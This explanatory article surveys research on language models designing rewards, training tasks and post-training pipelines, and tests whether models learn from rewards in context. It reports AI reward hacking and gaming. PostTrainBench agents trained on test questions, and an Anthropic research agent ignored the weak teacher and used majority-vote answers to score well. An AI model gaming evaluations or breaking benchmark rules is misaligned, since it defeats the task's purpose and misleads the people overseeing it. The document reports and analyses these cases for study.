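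False alarms caused trouble on the running and hopping robots. These tasks have no success signal, so the recorded success rate was always zero while the reward was high. The program therefore reported reward hacking in every round, and Haiku, which evidently did not identify the warning as false, responded by removing useful terms. For the hopper, the average return after this procedure was 525, compared with 882 for agents trained on the standard reward for the same total number of episodes.

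These controls partly support the pipeline reading, because advice written by people accounted for much of the performance. But the designer model also matters, since with the same prompt, Opus 5's first drafts averaged 84% on KeyCorridor and Haiku's averaged 52%. MiniGrid is public, and the researchers could not determine whether the models had seen its code, so it is unknown how much of these results comes from familiarity.

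### High scores and human judgement

Success on a robot task is harder to judge than whether an agent has reached a green square, and a policy can score well while moving in ways nobody wanted. In *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design*, two authors rated 257 video clips of policies from the reward searches the paper compares, without knowing which method had produced each clip. They judged how fully each policy completed its task and, for most clips, how natural the behaviour looked.

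| Task group | Average benchmark score | Average completion rating | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot arm (Meta-World) | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.78 |
| Simple simulated bodies (Gym MuJoCo) | 0.70 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Assisting a person (Assistax) | 0.24 | 0.45 | 0.36 |
| Humanoid (HumanoidBench) | 0.33 | 0.10 | 0.26 |

The two lowest correlations have different causes. The raters were more generous than the benchmark in the assistance tasks because the video often did not show whether the robot's tool was touching the person. They were much stricter in the humanoid tasks because the benchmark rewards upright forward movement that they did not regard as walking.

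Of the 67 humanoid policies, nine earned more than 75% of the reference reward. The raters judged all nine unnatural, and the published examples flail wildly. Low-scoring humanoids looked no better, receiving the lowest possible score in 70 of their 73 naturalness ratings.

In the most alarming case, a robot scratching a simulated patient's itch scored at least 75% of the reference reward. But at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with more than 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms, which would cause a real patient severe pain.

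This was a small study, and both raters knew its purpose. They agreed fairly well on completion (a correlation of 0.83 on the 24 clips both rated) but less well on naturalness (0.54 on 17 clips). The exact correlations in the table are therefore uncertain, but few people would dispute the verdict on the scratching robot.

### Faults in the reward and faults in the score

A policy may behave badly because the designer model wrote a flawed reward or because the experimenters used a flawed score to judge the policy. Comparing the reward and the score with human judgement helps show which is flawed.

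| Written reward | Benchmark score | Human judgement | Example | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Bad | The agent that walks in circles | The written reward |
| High | High | Bad | The flailing humanoid | The score, and perhaps the written reward as well |
| High | Lower | Good | The slower, more natural run that students preferred in the Eureka experiments | The score |

The BIRD researchers confirmed that the humanoid's reference reward itself was at fault. They scripted two policies by hand, one that hopped while facing backwards and one that rocked in place, and these earned about as much reference reward as the high-scoring trained policies. The loophole therefore exists regardless of what reward function a designer model writes. Potential-based shaping would not close it, since it preserves the best policy under the original reward, even if that policy is bad.

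The written rewards may still be partly responsible. A search that ranks candidates by a faulty score can select a reward that leads to flailing, but a designer model could still have included terms for a normal gait. Methods that used a vision-language model to judge videos, without access to the reference reward, did not reliably produce natural behaviour either. This may be partly because the judge was least accurate on the best policies. Its average error on high-scoring clips was about 0.42 on a scale from 0 to 1, almost twice its error on other clips.

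Assistax also includes a reward meant to reflect human preferences, and the scratching robot's policy did poorly on it. Checking that reward would have made the problem easier to catch, but the search never used it.

Faulty scores also affect the earlier experiments that compared model-written rewards with human-written ones. A model's reward may lead to higher fitness than a person's because it teaches the task better or because the agent trained on it exploits the fitness measure more thoroughly, and someone has to watch the agent's behaviour to tell which.

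### Writing preferences about manner into the reward

Task descriptions usually specify a result and leave the manner unstated. Two projects from 2026 tried to include the manner in the reward.

*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language* (Qian, Diaz and colleagues, 2026) starts from a limit on ordinary reward functions, which depend only on the current state and action. For example, a rescue robot might need to deliver all supplies of one type before switching to another. If the state does not record what the robot delivered last, an ordinary reward function cannot distinguish a correct delivery from an incorrect one.

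The proposed solution uses two rewards for an agent that chooses among subtasks such as "pick up an apple". The high-level reward depends on the previous subtask, the current state and the next subtask, so it can encode preferences about the order of subtasks. The low-level reward depends on the state, the current subtask and the action, so it can encode preferences about how to carry out each subtask. Adding the last delivery to the state would also solve the rescue problem, but someone would have to anticipate that the state needed this information.

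GPT-4o wrote 24 candidate rewards of each kind for three simulated tasks, without access to a fitness score. The figures below show how many of the agents that completed the task also followed the stated preferences perfectly.

| Task and preferences | Ordinary reward | Two-level reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rescue: finish one type of supply first, avoid hazards while carrying | 12.5% | 69.2% |
| Household: alternate apples and eggs, avoid a stool when handling eggs | 0% | 62.5% |
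| Kitchen: chop ingredients in a given order | 10.0% | 92.9% |

Trying to express a preference could even backfire. In the household task, agents trained with ordinary rewards incurred larger penalties for being near the stool than agents whose reward did not mention it. GPT-4o's reward penalized being near the stool only when an agent picked up or put down an egg, so it did not discourage agents from passing near the stool on the way.

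The kitchen task is the most informative, because ordinary rewards could have expressed the preference there, but only one did. The code for an ordinary reward had to use coordinates to recognise that the agent was chopping an onion, while the two-level version could refer to a subtask by name. GPT-4o's success thus depended heavily on the vocabulary people gave it. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the two-level structure, since the prompts for ordinary rewards left out the subtask descriptions.

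Thirty people, half assigned to the rescue task and half to the kitchen task, watched videos and rated how well agents followed the instructions, from 1 to 5. In the rescue task, the average overall rating was 4.64 for two-level rewards and 3.46 for ordinary ones. In the kitchen task, the averages were 4.47 and 1.70. Ratings for avoiding hazards were similar, as expected, because the state already shows whether the robot is carrying something.

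Some preferences are hard to put into code even with the right vocabulary. *ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a four-legged robot that has to trot, which means moving diagonally opposite legs together. The robot may instead learn to pull itself along with its front legs and drag its hind legs, and still earn a high reward for moving forward.

The system keeps a tree of every reward it has tried, each stored with the trained policy, its statistics and a description of its behaviour. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro writes the description from videos. Three instances of Claude Sonnet 4.5 then discuss the record. One proposes a change, another criticises it, and the third decides which earlier reward to revise and how.

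A panel of three other vision-language models rated ROOT's policies 4.14 out of 5 on average across seven tasks, compared with 3.56 for the best competing method. These ratings need caution because the panel also rated inaccurate trots highly. It gave one competitor's trot 3.94, although its accuracy was 0%, measured from the robot's leg contacts, speed and stability. Another competitor's trot received 4.61 with an accuracy of 9.8%. ROOT's trot had the highest accuracy, at 86.8%.

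People preferred ROOT's policies in 51% to 63% of comparisons on three tasks. On two of these, crawling sideways like a crab and creeping like a spider, competing methods had better leg coordination than ROOT. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that coordination alone does not capture what people look for. However, the percentages pool comparisons with all five competitors, two of which had coordination scores below 2% on the crab task, so ROOT could have won most comparisons without beating the best competitor.

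The system's record of past attempts seems to matter a great deal. Without it, average accuracy on three tasks fell from 51% to 11%, and removing the video descriptions as well lowered it to 2%. Each figure comes from one selected policy per task, so it is unclear how much the figures would change if the searches were repeated. The trotting policy also worked on a physical robot, where it kept the diagonal pattern and had a steadier rhythm than the manufacturer's controller.

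In both projects, people specified how they wanted the agent to behave, down to which legs should move together. A designer model can evidently write better rewards for such preferences when it has suitable terms or can use descriptions of the results. Neither project tested whether a model would add an obvious but unstated requirement, such as not crushing a patient's arm.

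## When the trained agent is another language model

A robot controller usually starts training with random weights, and its reward code reads variables such as position and speed. A language model used as the sub-agent can already do a lot before training, and its behaviour is text, so whoever writes the reward function has to decide what makes an answer good and how a program can detect it.

| Kind of reward | How it scores a response | Typical use |
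|---|---|---|
| Answer checker | Code extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one | Mathematics |
| Tests | A program runs the code in the response on sample inputs | Programming |
| Rubric | A judging model checks the response against a list of criteria, each worth points | Medical advice |
| Judging model | A model gives the whole response a score | Conversation, translation |

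A rubric for a question about headaches might give two points for asking how long the pain has lasted, give three for naming the symptoms that need urgent care, and subtract four for recommending a dangerous dose. A designer model can write this in plain English, without any variables. But the reward is only as good as the judging model that applies it. An answer that listed every warning sign in medicine would earn most of the points but do little to help a worried patient.

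The designer may also choose much more than the reward. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models* (Li, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes environments in which a language model acts by writing text or calling software tools, and might observe a web page or the output of a program. Software can generate such environments, so a designer model can also set the tasks, the data and sometimes the training method. That makes it harder to tell which of its choices produced an improvement.

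### A checker for an arithmetic problem

Suppose the question is how many eggs are in seven boxes of twelve. In the illustrative checker below, `correct` is the text "84".

```python
def reward(response, correct):
    numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+", response)
    return 1.0 if correct in numbers else 0.0
```

The code collects every whole number in the response and gives a reward if 84 is among them. A sub-agent can earn the reward by writing every number from 1 to 100. The obvious fix, comparing only the last number with the correct answer, leaves some faults and adds a new one.

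| Response | Any number | Last number only |
|---|---|---|
| "12 × 7 = 84" | 1 | 1 |
| All the numbers from 1 to 100 | 1 | 0 |
| "The answer is 3.84" | 1 | 1 |
| "The answer is 84.00" | 1 | 0 |
| Faulty working that happens to end in 84 | 1 | 1 |

The pattern does not recognise decimal points, so the code splits 3.84 into 3 and 84, and 84.00 into 84 and 00. A better pattern would fix both errors. No checker that looks only at the final answer can catch the faulty working in the last row.

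How much such faults matter depends on how training uses the scores. A common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which the model writes several responses to the same prompt and training compares them with each other. Li and colleagues give the central quantity, called the advantage, as

advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely. If two of eight responses are correct, each correct one has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73 and each wrong one has −0.58. If all eight score the same, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. A language model given problems that are too hard for it therefore has no reward signal to learn from, like an agent that never finds the green square.

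Subtracting the mean cancels any bonus that every response receives. Dividing by the standard deviation is riskier because it can magnify a trivial bonus. On a hard problem, all eight answers might be wrong, with one earning 0.01 for neat formatting. That answer's advantage is then about 2.65, the same as if it had been the only correct answer in the group, and the formatting bonus provides the whole training signal.

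### A reward for each question

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses GPT-5 agents to choose or construct a reward for each training question.

1. A router reads the question, the sub-agent's response and a reference answer. It decides whether the library of reward tools contains a suitable one. The library starts with a single general-purpose reward model, which is a network trained to score responses.
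2. If a suitable tool exists, the router selects it by its description.
3. If not, and the task calls for judgement, an agent searches the public repository Hugging Face for a small reward model that fits the task, downloads it and wraps it as a function.
4. If the task has a checkable answer, another agent plans up to five ways of verifying it and writes the best one in Python.
5. Before a new tool enters the library, the system compares a downloaded model with its documentation, or analyses and runs newly written code.

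The researchers trained two language models of about eight billion parameters (adjustable weights) on a mixture of mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. The table shows their average scores on nine test sets.

| Source of the reward | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 37.8 | 29.1 |
| One general reward model (SkyLlama) | 23.5 | 29.3 |
| GPT-5 as judge | 39.9 | 45.9 |
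| Rewards chosen by people for each type of task | 33.6 | 44.4 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | about 47.1 |

The last figure is calculated from a reported gain of 61.9%. RLAR's lead over GPT-5 as judge is small, and the scores have no error ranges. The cost saving is clearer, since RLAR used about 80% fewer paid tokens and 75% fewer hours of training hardware.

With Llama, nearly 90% of RLAR's gain came from mathematics. More than a third of the gain came from solving four more problems out of 60 from AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. The trained model's conversation score fell slightly below the untrained model's.

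Llama's score on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math word problems, fell from 60.5% to 42.4% with the human-chosen reward and rose to 73.6% with RLAR. This gap is puzzling because the human-chosen reward checked for an exact match with the correct number, which is roughly what RLAR's code-writing agent would produce. The same human-chosen reward brought Qwen to 95.3%. The cause of Llama's gap may be unstable training or small differences in how the checkers read an answer.

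Answer format probably explains another odd result. Three ready-made reward models cut Qwen's GSM8K score to exactly zero, while two of them more than tripled its score on harder competition problems, to 67% and 73%. A model that can solve those problems is unlikely to have lost the ability to do grade-school arithmetic. More likely, it began writing its answers in a form that the test's matching code missed. The reward models scored general quality and did not specifically reward the expected format.

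RLAR also did well at choosing among existing reward models. On RewardBench-V2, which tests whether a reward model prefers better responses, its selector was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 87.2% for the best single model. Choosing a reward model is useful in practice, but it is a different skill from writing a reward.

The main RLAR comparison did not include a random-reward baseline. Random rewards have sometimes improved language models' benchmark scores, so part of RLAR's gain may not depend on the quality of its rewards.

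### A model that redesigns its own training tasks

In *From Trainee to Trainer*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) kept the reward fixed and let a language model change the tasks. Their puzzle places several agents on a grid with holes. A language model must write each agent a path that reaches its goal without hitting another agent or falling in. Agents may wait for others to pass.

The researchers wrote the reward themselves. A plan counts as valid only if it passes eight checks, several of which close loopholes. For example, the check on starting positions stops a response from placing every agent on its goal from the beginning, and the check on the number of agents stops it from leaving out the one that gets in the way. A valid plan earns between 0.3 and 1, depending on how close its total length is to the shortest possible.

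A penalty for long responses complicates this. It starts at 1,500 tokens and reaches −1 at 4,096, and early in training it has the same weight as correctness. A perfect plan that takes 4,096 tokens to write then scores

0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0

which is also the score of a short wrong answer. A valid but inefficient plan of that length scores less than the short wrong answer. On difficult maps, the reward could initially favour giving up quickly. The fault disappears as responses get shorter, because the weights shift to 0.8 for correctness and 0.2 for length. Even the worst valid plan then scores at least 0.04.

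The trained model was Qwen3-4B, which has four billion parameters. After each round of training, it read a breakdown of its failures by map size and proposed settings for the next round. For each of eight map sizes, it could set the share of training puzzles, the density of holes and the share of puzzles that require waiting. All training puzzles had two agents, while the test puzzles had three, four or five.

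| Condition | 3 agents | 4 agents | 5 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, no training | 14.8% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| Trained on fixed random settings | 40.4% | 26.7% | 15.1% |
| Trained on settings from its untrained self | 45.2% | 27.6% | 16.0% |
| Trained on settings from its current self | 51.7% | 33.1% | 18.7% |
| Kimi K2.5, no training on the puzzle | 46.2% | 27.0% | 13.5% |

The published results do not support the paper's claim that the small model outperforms much larger ones, such as GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, "as environment designers". The larger models solved the test puzzles themselves and never designed any settings. The comparison shows that a small model trained on this kind of puzzle can solve it better than large models that were not. A larger model might well be the better designer.

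The comparison with the untrained model does concern design. The untrained Qwen3-4B dropped the four largest map sizes in its first redesign and used the whole budget on small ones. The prompt's emphasis on having the learner master simpler tasks before harder ones may have encouraged this. The model in training kept all eight sizes, gave the largest share to maps just below the limit of its ability, and cut the share of the largest map from 5% to 3%.

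Chen and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning made the model better at diagnosing its own weaknesses. A simpler explanation is that practice on the puzzle made it better at reasoning about the puzzle, no matter whose weaknesses it was reading about. Having the trained model design settings for a different learner with different failures would help distinguish these explanations.

The result also depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompt included a full description of the training algorithm, success with three agents fell to 38.8%, below the result for fixed random settings. The researchers chose the final prompt from several versions based on results on the same test puzzles, and the scores have no error ranges, so the advantage is probably somewhat overstated.

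### Agents in charge of post-training

In other experiments, the designer controls nearly everything. It is a language model agent that writes and runs code over many steps, and its task is to post-train a smaller model.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent^2 RL-Bench*, set six such tasks at three levels of difficulty. The easiest level needs only a fixed dataset and a rule that scores answers. The hardest requires online reinforcement learning, in which the small model acts in an environment and is trained on the record of what it did. They tested five agent systems driven by six language models.

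The best result came on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks. One agent trained the small model on examples, then applied GRPO to the model's attempts in the simulation, raising the model's score from 5.97 to 93.28. ALFWorld provides a signal for whether a task is complete, so the agent had to build a working training loop but not invent a measure of success. On DeepSearchQA, a test of research through search, the gain of 2.75 was within the noise. Replacing only the language model used in an agent could raise the gain on an interactive task from almost nothing to 78 percentage points.

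The agents' best final method was usually supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate example answers. Online reinforcement learning was best only on ALFWorld. Supervised fine-tuning does not use a reward function, so an agent that chooses it shows skill at finding or making good examples rather than at designing rewards.

The same preference is even stronger in *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026). An agent receives a small base model, one benchmark on which to improve it, internet access and ten hours on a single H100, a powerful graphics processor. It gets no starter code or training data. *PostTrainBench* combines four base models with seven tests covering mathematics, science, programming, function calling (writing correct commands for software tools), creative writing and health advice.

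Every agent used supervised fine-tuning as its main method. Only two, both based on Claude models, also used reinforcement learning. Sonnet 4.6 did so on 33% of tasks and Opus 4.6 on 3%, always as a second stage after supervised training. Their rewards were simple checks for an exact match, much like the arithmetic checker above. Rank and colleagues suggest that agents treat the choice of method as settled and put their effort into data and settings. They also note that examples of supervised fine-tuning are very common on the internet, and so in the agents' training data.

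It is unclear whether the reinforcement learning helped. Sonnet 4.6 tried it on both programming and GSM8K. Its programming score of 42.4% was the highest of any agent, but it scored only 25.7% on GSM8K. Each figure comes from a single run per base model. Sonnet's overall score was 16.4%, well below the best agent's.

### What the PostTrainBench score measures

In the March 2026 paper, the best agent, Opus 4.6, reached an overall score of 23.2%. The base models scored 7.5% without training, and the official instruction-tuned versions, which the models' developers had post-trained themselves, scored 51.1%. The weight of each test is

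wᵢ ∝ 1 / (official scoreᵢ − base scoreᵢ)

so that closing the whole gap on any one of the seven tests adds the same amount, about 6.2 points.

Under these weights, function calling accounts for about 5.6 points of Opus 4.6's 15.7-point gain, with the function-calling score rising from 1.5% to 75.9%. Another 3.8 points came from GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, where the score rose from 8.5% to 25.5%. Random guessing on GPQA would score 25%, so the small models may have learned little more than to give their answers in the required form.

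Putting a few worked examples in the base models' prompts achieved much of the same improvement without any training, raising the overall score to 18.1%. Apart from function calling, the models that Opus 4.6 spent ten hours post-training did no better on average than the base models given those examples. Rank and colleagues expect that agents can reach about 30% mainly by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers, and that going much further will require harder methods, including reinforcement learning.

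Agents did beat the official models in three cases. The largest difference was on function calling, where an agent running GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89%, compared with 67% for Google's own version. Google had trained its version for general use, while the agent had trained for a single test.

Some agents broke the benchmark's rules, most often by training on test questions. A judging model inspects the code from each run, and any run it flags receives the score of the untrained base model, which lowers the agent's average. The judge can miss violations, which can raise the average, and it can also flag runs that followed the rules.

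The effect on a single test can be large. Opus 4.6 received 12 flags in 84 runs, and eight of those flags came from its 12 runs on the programming test. If each flag belongs to a different run, two-thirds of its programming results are the base models' scores. That would help explain why Opus 4.6, the top-ranked agent, scored 24.7% on this test, while Gemini 3.1 Pro, which had no flags, scored 40.2%. The overall score thus depends on both an agent's skill and its compliance, and a low score could come from a lack of either.

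### Newer results

Scores have risen since March. In the version of *PostTrainBench* presented at ICML 2026, the best agent scores 27.9%, while the official models still score 51.1%.

Gao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo*, report higher scores from their own runs of an updated version of the benchmark: 36.4% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, 29.5% for GLM-5.2 and 27.8% for GPT-5.5. These runs used a less powerful graphics processor than the official ones, but the agents had workflow instructions and local copies of datasets that other agents had used successfully. The changes made little overall difference for GPT-5.5, whose official score is 27.2%.

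The project mainly aimed to train an agent to do post-training. The researchers turned published datasets into 281 practice tasks and had leading models attempt them. They discarded attempts in which these models cheated, followed poor procedures or failed to improve the small model. Then they fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model, on the remaining 324. Its score rose from 13.1% to 30.0%, slightly above GPT-5.5's in the same setting.

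A model can evidently learn to post-train models from examples of other models doing it. The examples showed agents how to examine failures before changing the recipe, handle special tokens correctly and submit the result in the right format. Much of the improvement may come from avoiding basic mistakes in these steps. The overall score does not show whether the agent also became better at writing rewards. The agent was itself trained with supervised learning.

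### Training signals from a weaker teacher

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes agents that had to design a training signal from unreliable information. A weak language model served as the teacher of a stronger base model, and nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to make the strong model learn as much as possible from the weak one's labels. The measure of success was the share of the performance gap recovered:

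(trained strong model − weak teacher) / (best possible strong model − weak teacher)

If the teacher scores 60%, the strong model could reach 80% with perfect labels and it actually reaches 75%, the share is 0.75.

Two human researchers spent seven days refining four existing methods and recovered 0.23 of the gap. The agents reached 0.97 after another five days and a combined 800 hours of work. They could submit each idea to a server and receive its score, so this was a long search with feedback, like Eureka's, but the agents had far more freedom in what to propose.

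The best method also worked on tasks the agents had not used, recovering 0.94 of the gap in mathematics and 0.47 in programming. The second-best recovered 0.75 in mathematics but lowered performance in programming. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, it found no statistically significant improvement. Anthropic tested only one idea there, using a simple measure, but it also observes that the agents tend to exploit features of the particular models and datasets they are given.

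One agent found a signal that scored well without solving the problem. It noticed that the most common answer to a mathematics question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the strong model choose that answer. Anthropic detected and disqualified this entry. The signal was a good way to get correct answers on that dataset, but it was useless for learning how a weaker supervisor can train a stronger model, which was the purpose of the experiment.

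## Whether prompted models learn from reward in context

The best score from Anthropic's agents rose substantially over several days. Earlier scores may have guided the agents, or the best score may have risen only because they made so many attempts. The same uncertainty arises whenever a language model with fixed weights seems to improve from rewards in its prompt.

### What would count as learning from reward

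A model learns from reward in context if the reward values in its prompt make its later attempts better. A rise in the best result so far does not establish this, since extra attempts alone will raise it. Old attempts in the prompt can also help without any scores, because they show the model the answer format and approaches that suit the task.

To rule out these explanations, experimenters can keep the attempts in the prompt and change the rewards.

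| Change to the rewards | What the prompt loses |
|---|---|
| Remove them | All information from the rewards |
| Make them constant | Any difference between good and bad attempts |
| Shuffle them among the attempts | The link between an attempt and its score, though the numbers stay the same |
| Flip them, so that the best attempt has the lowest score | The true ranking, with a false one in its place |

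A model that learns from reward should improve less after any of the first three changes and get worse after the last. A constant reward needs careful interpretation, because a score of zero for every attempt signals to the model that every attempt failed.

If the rewards are false from the start, the model makes different attempts, and its prompt soon differs from one with true rewards in more than the rewards. A stricter test gives the model a fixed set of attempts and changes only the rewards.

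Three studies of ordinary language models include some of these controls. *LLMs Are In-Context Bandit Reinforcement Learners* (Monea, Bosselut and colleagues, 2024) had models learn to classify short texts. *Reward Is Enough* (Song, Moeini and colleagues, 2025) used puzzles, creative writing, science tasks and mathematics. *Do LLMs Learn from Rewards in Context?* (Kwon, Koh and colleagues, 2026) used programming and science tasks.

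| Study | Removed | Constant | Random | Flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monea and colleagues | Yes | No | Partly (10% of rewards false) | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | Yes, with a changed instruction | Yes (all zero) | No | No |
| Kwon and colleagues | Yes | Yes (all zero), in one experiment | Yes | Yes |

The random rewards in the Kwon study came from the distribution of real rewards, which makes this control very similar to shuffling.

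### Two buttons

Learning from reward also requires trying actions whose reward is still unknown. Suppose one button gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.6 and another gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.4, and otherwise the reward is 0. A learner that doesn't know which button is better presses each once. The chance that only the worse button gives a reward is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16.

A greedy learner, which always picks the button with the higher average so far, then keeps pressing the worse button forever. That button has paid once, so its average stays above zero even if it falls, while the better button's average remains at zero because the learner never presses it again.

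The learner can also get stuck on the worse button if neither button gives a reward at first, which has a probability of 0.24. It then picks at random until one gives a reward and stays with that one, which is the worse button 40% of the time. This raises the total risk to at least 0.16 + 0.096, or about 26%.

Testing both buttons for longer reduces the risk slowly. After ten presses of each, the worse button is still ahead about 13% of the time, and after 50 presses of each, about 2%. But each press of the worse button earns 0.2 less on average, so a good learner explores a lot early on and less later. A standard algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound) adds a bonus to each button's average, with larger bonuses for buttons it has seldom tried. Thompson sampling, another standard algorithm, draws a plausible payout rate for each button from the evidence so far and picks the button with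 the highest rate.

A greedy learner responds to every reward it receives but can still settle on a poor choice because it stops exploring. A language model could fail the same way even if it interprets rewards correctly.

### Early tests with GPT-4

*Can Large Language Models Explore In-Context?* (Krishnamurthy, Harris and colleagues, 2024) tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2 on a version of this problem with five buttons. One button gave a reward with probability 0.6 and the other four with probability 0.4. The researchers tried many prompts, all of which described the problem and the results of earlier choices, either as a raw list or as the average reward for each button. Some prompts also included a hint about the need to explore or an instruction to reason before choosing.

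A hundred rounds were too few to tell good methods from bad ones by total reward, so the researchers counted the runs in which a method never chose the best button in the second half.

| Method | Runs that never chose the best button in the last 50 rounds |
|---|---|
| Thompson sampling | 1% |
| UCB | 2% |
| Greedy learner | 48% |
| GPT-4, basic prompt | 50% |
| GPT-4, averages supplied | 60% |
| GPT-4, hint, averages and repeated request to reason | 0% |

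Each GPT-4 figure comes from only ten runs, but the result was similar in a longer test with the basic prompt, where more than 60% of runs failed over 500 rounds. Some GPT-4 prompts asked for a probability for each button. These prompts avoided that failure but caused another, because the model kept choosing all five buttons about equally often.

Only the last prompt in the table worked. In a longer test with 40 runs, 3% of runs with this prompt failed, compared with 12% when the prompt listed the raw history instead of the averages. But over 200 rounds, this prompt had a lower median reward than both the raw-history prompt and the greedy learner. A greedy learner does well in runs where it happens to find the best button, so its median can be high even when many runs fail. Avoiding those failures should lead to more reward over a longer period.

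The successful prompt also included averages that ordinary code had calculated. Calculating them is easy with five buttons, but a task where every situation is new may have no simple averages to supply.

### Reading rewards and choosing what to try

Newer models have largely solved the arithmetic part of the problem. In *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2025), models read the full reward history of five buttons and had to name the one with the highest average. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 struggled with long histories and with averages that were close together, while GPT-5-mini was right every time.

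This is clear evidence that a current model can use reward values in its prompt when the task is simple and the instruction asks for it. In harder versions, where the best button depended on other information such as numbers on a screen, all the models did worse than linear regression, a basic statistical method. They did worse even on a text-based task that did not fit the assumptions of linear regression, where the regression was right only 70% of the time.

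Models still explore poorly in many settings:

- In *Failing to Explore* (2026), simple programs that explored first and then used what they had found beat the language models on every task. When searching for the highest point on a hidden landscape, Qwen2.5-7B often settled near a minor peak and spent its remaining tries close by.
- *Comparing Exploration-Exploitation Strategies of LLMs and Humans* (2025) reports that reasoning before answering brought models up to human levels of deliberate exploration when payouts were stable, but not when they changed over time.
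- Karim and Keon (2026), in *Explore or Confirm?*, simulated laboratory measurements with random errors. Three of five models spent most of their budget re-testing candidates, while another trusted single readings too much in one of the settings. A list of untried candidates reduced the re-testing, so part of the problem was coming up with something new to try.

A model can work out a good strategy and still not follow it. *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025) examined the reasoning that Google's Gemma2 27B wrote before each choice. The reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but in 58% of those cases the model picked the best option it had already tried, even though its reasoning favoured another. Training can narrow such gaps, and *EVOLvE* (2024) reports that fine-tuning brought a small Gemini model close to UCB's performance on some tasks.

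A model's prior knowledge can also compete with the rewards. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) gave the options names that pointed towards or away from the best choice. The table shows normalised regret after nine turns with three options, where 0 means the model lost nothing compared with always making the best choice.

| Model | Setting | Helpful names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Buttons | 0.00 | 0.79 |
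| OLMo-3.1-32B | Clothing | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Buttons | 0.13 | 0.27 |

With the clothing names, OLMo tried only one option per run, so it learned nothing from comparing rewards. It did perfectly when the names were helpful and as badly as possible when they were misleading. Gemini tried nearly all the options, which slightly hurt its performance when the names were helpful but protected it when they were misleading. A model can therefore do well on a familiar task entirely because of the wording.

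### Learning to classify from right and wrong

In the study by Monea and colleagues, a model had to sort thousands of customer messages to a bank into 77 categories. A program marked each guess right or wrong but did not give the correct category after a wrong guess, so the model had to find it by guessing when similar messages came up.

The models learned very little when the prompt contained all past guesses with their verdicts, but they learned well when the program kept only the correct ones. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 6% to 72% when each prompt included a random tenth of the correct guesses. Across five classification tasks, the successful methods improved the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B by 29 to 74 percentage points.

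The methods needed some randomness to make the models explore. One method kept as many correct guesses as would fit in the prompt and made the model's choices more random. This worked, but accuracy sometimes fell suddenly before recovering. Using a different random selection for each message gave steadier progress on the tasks with the most categories. Larger models generally learned more and were more stable.

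Control experiments clearly showed that reward information drove the learning. Accuracy barely improved when the researchers removed or flipped the rewards. They also replaced the category names with meaningless labels, such as "label" followed by a number, so that a model could not guess the category from its name. On a task with 150 categories, Llama's accuracy still rose from 0.8% to 27.6% with rewards, but it did not improve at all without them.

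But in the best-performing methods, a program used the rewards to filter out the model's mistakes. The model saw only correct examples, so it could imitate them without using the rewards itself. The examples did come from the model's own guesses, which is an important difference from ordinary in-context learning.

The random-selection method with mistakes left in is a better test of the model itself, because the model then needs the verdicts to tell good examples from bad ones. The models still learned in this condition, though less, while the same method without verdicts gave almost no improvement. So even these fairly small models made some use of the reward values.

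Mistakes could be expected to help little, because a wrong guess rules out only one of the 77 categories, while a correct one identifies the answer. If all the categories seem equally likely, a correct guess provides log₂ 77 = 6.3 bits of information and a wrong one log₂ (77/76) = 0.02 bits. This doesn't explain why mistakes did harm, but the models may have tended to copy whatever was in the prompt, including answers marked as wrong. The models also had to give a category immediately, and Monea and colleagues suggest that they might learn more from mistakes if they could reason about them first.

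### The claim that reinforcement learning emerges from prompting

Song and colleagues make the stronger claim that reinforcement learning emerges in language models while they answer prompts. Their prompt includes as many earlier attempts as will fit, each with its rewards. In the main version, they alternately instruct the model to try something completely different and to give its best answer based on what has scored well.

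One of their tasks is the Game of 24, in which a player has to combine four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 wrote the solutions and, with a different prompt, also scored each step from 0 to 3 according to whether 24 still seemed reachable. An example in the paper has the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13:

| Step | Reward |
|---|---|
| 9 + 10 = 19 | 3 |
| 19 − 13 = 6 | 3 |
| 6 + 4 = 10 | 0 |

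The rewards show that only the last step went wrong. A model that reads them can keep the first two steps and finish with 6 × 4 = 24.

The researchers gave the main methods 50 attempts at each of 100 puzzles and counted a puzzle as solved if any attempt was correct.

| Method | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| One step-by-step answer | 6% |
| Reflexion (the model writes reflections on its past attempts) | 44% |
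| Self-Refine (the model criticises and revises its answers) | 47% |
| Independent attempts | 49% |
| Rewards in the prompt, alternating instructions | 90% |
| Rewards in the prompt, model chooses whether to explore | 84% |

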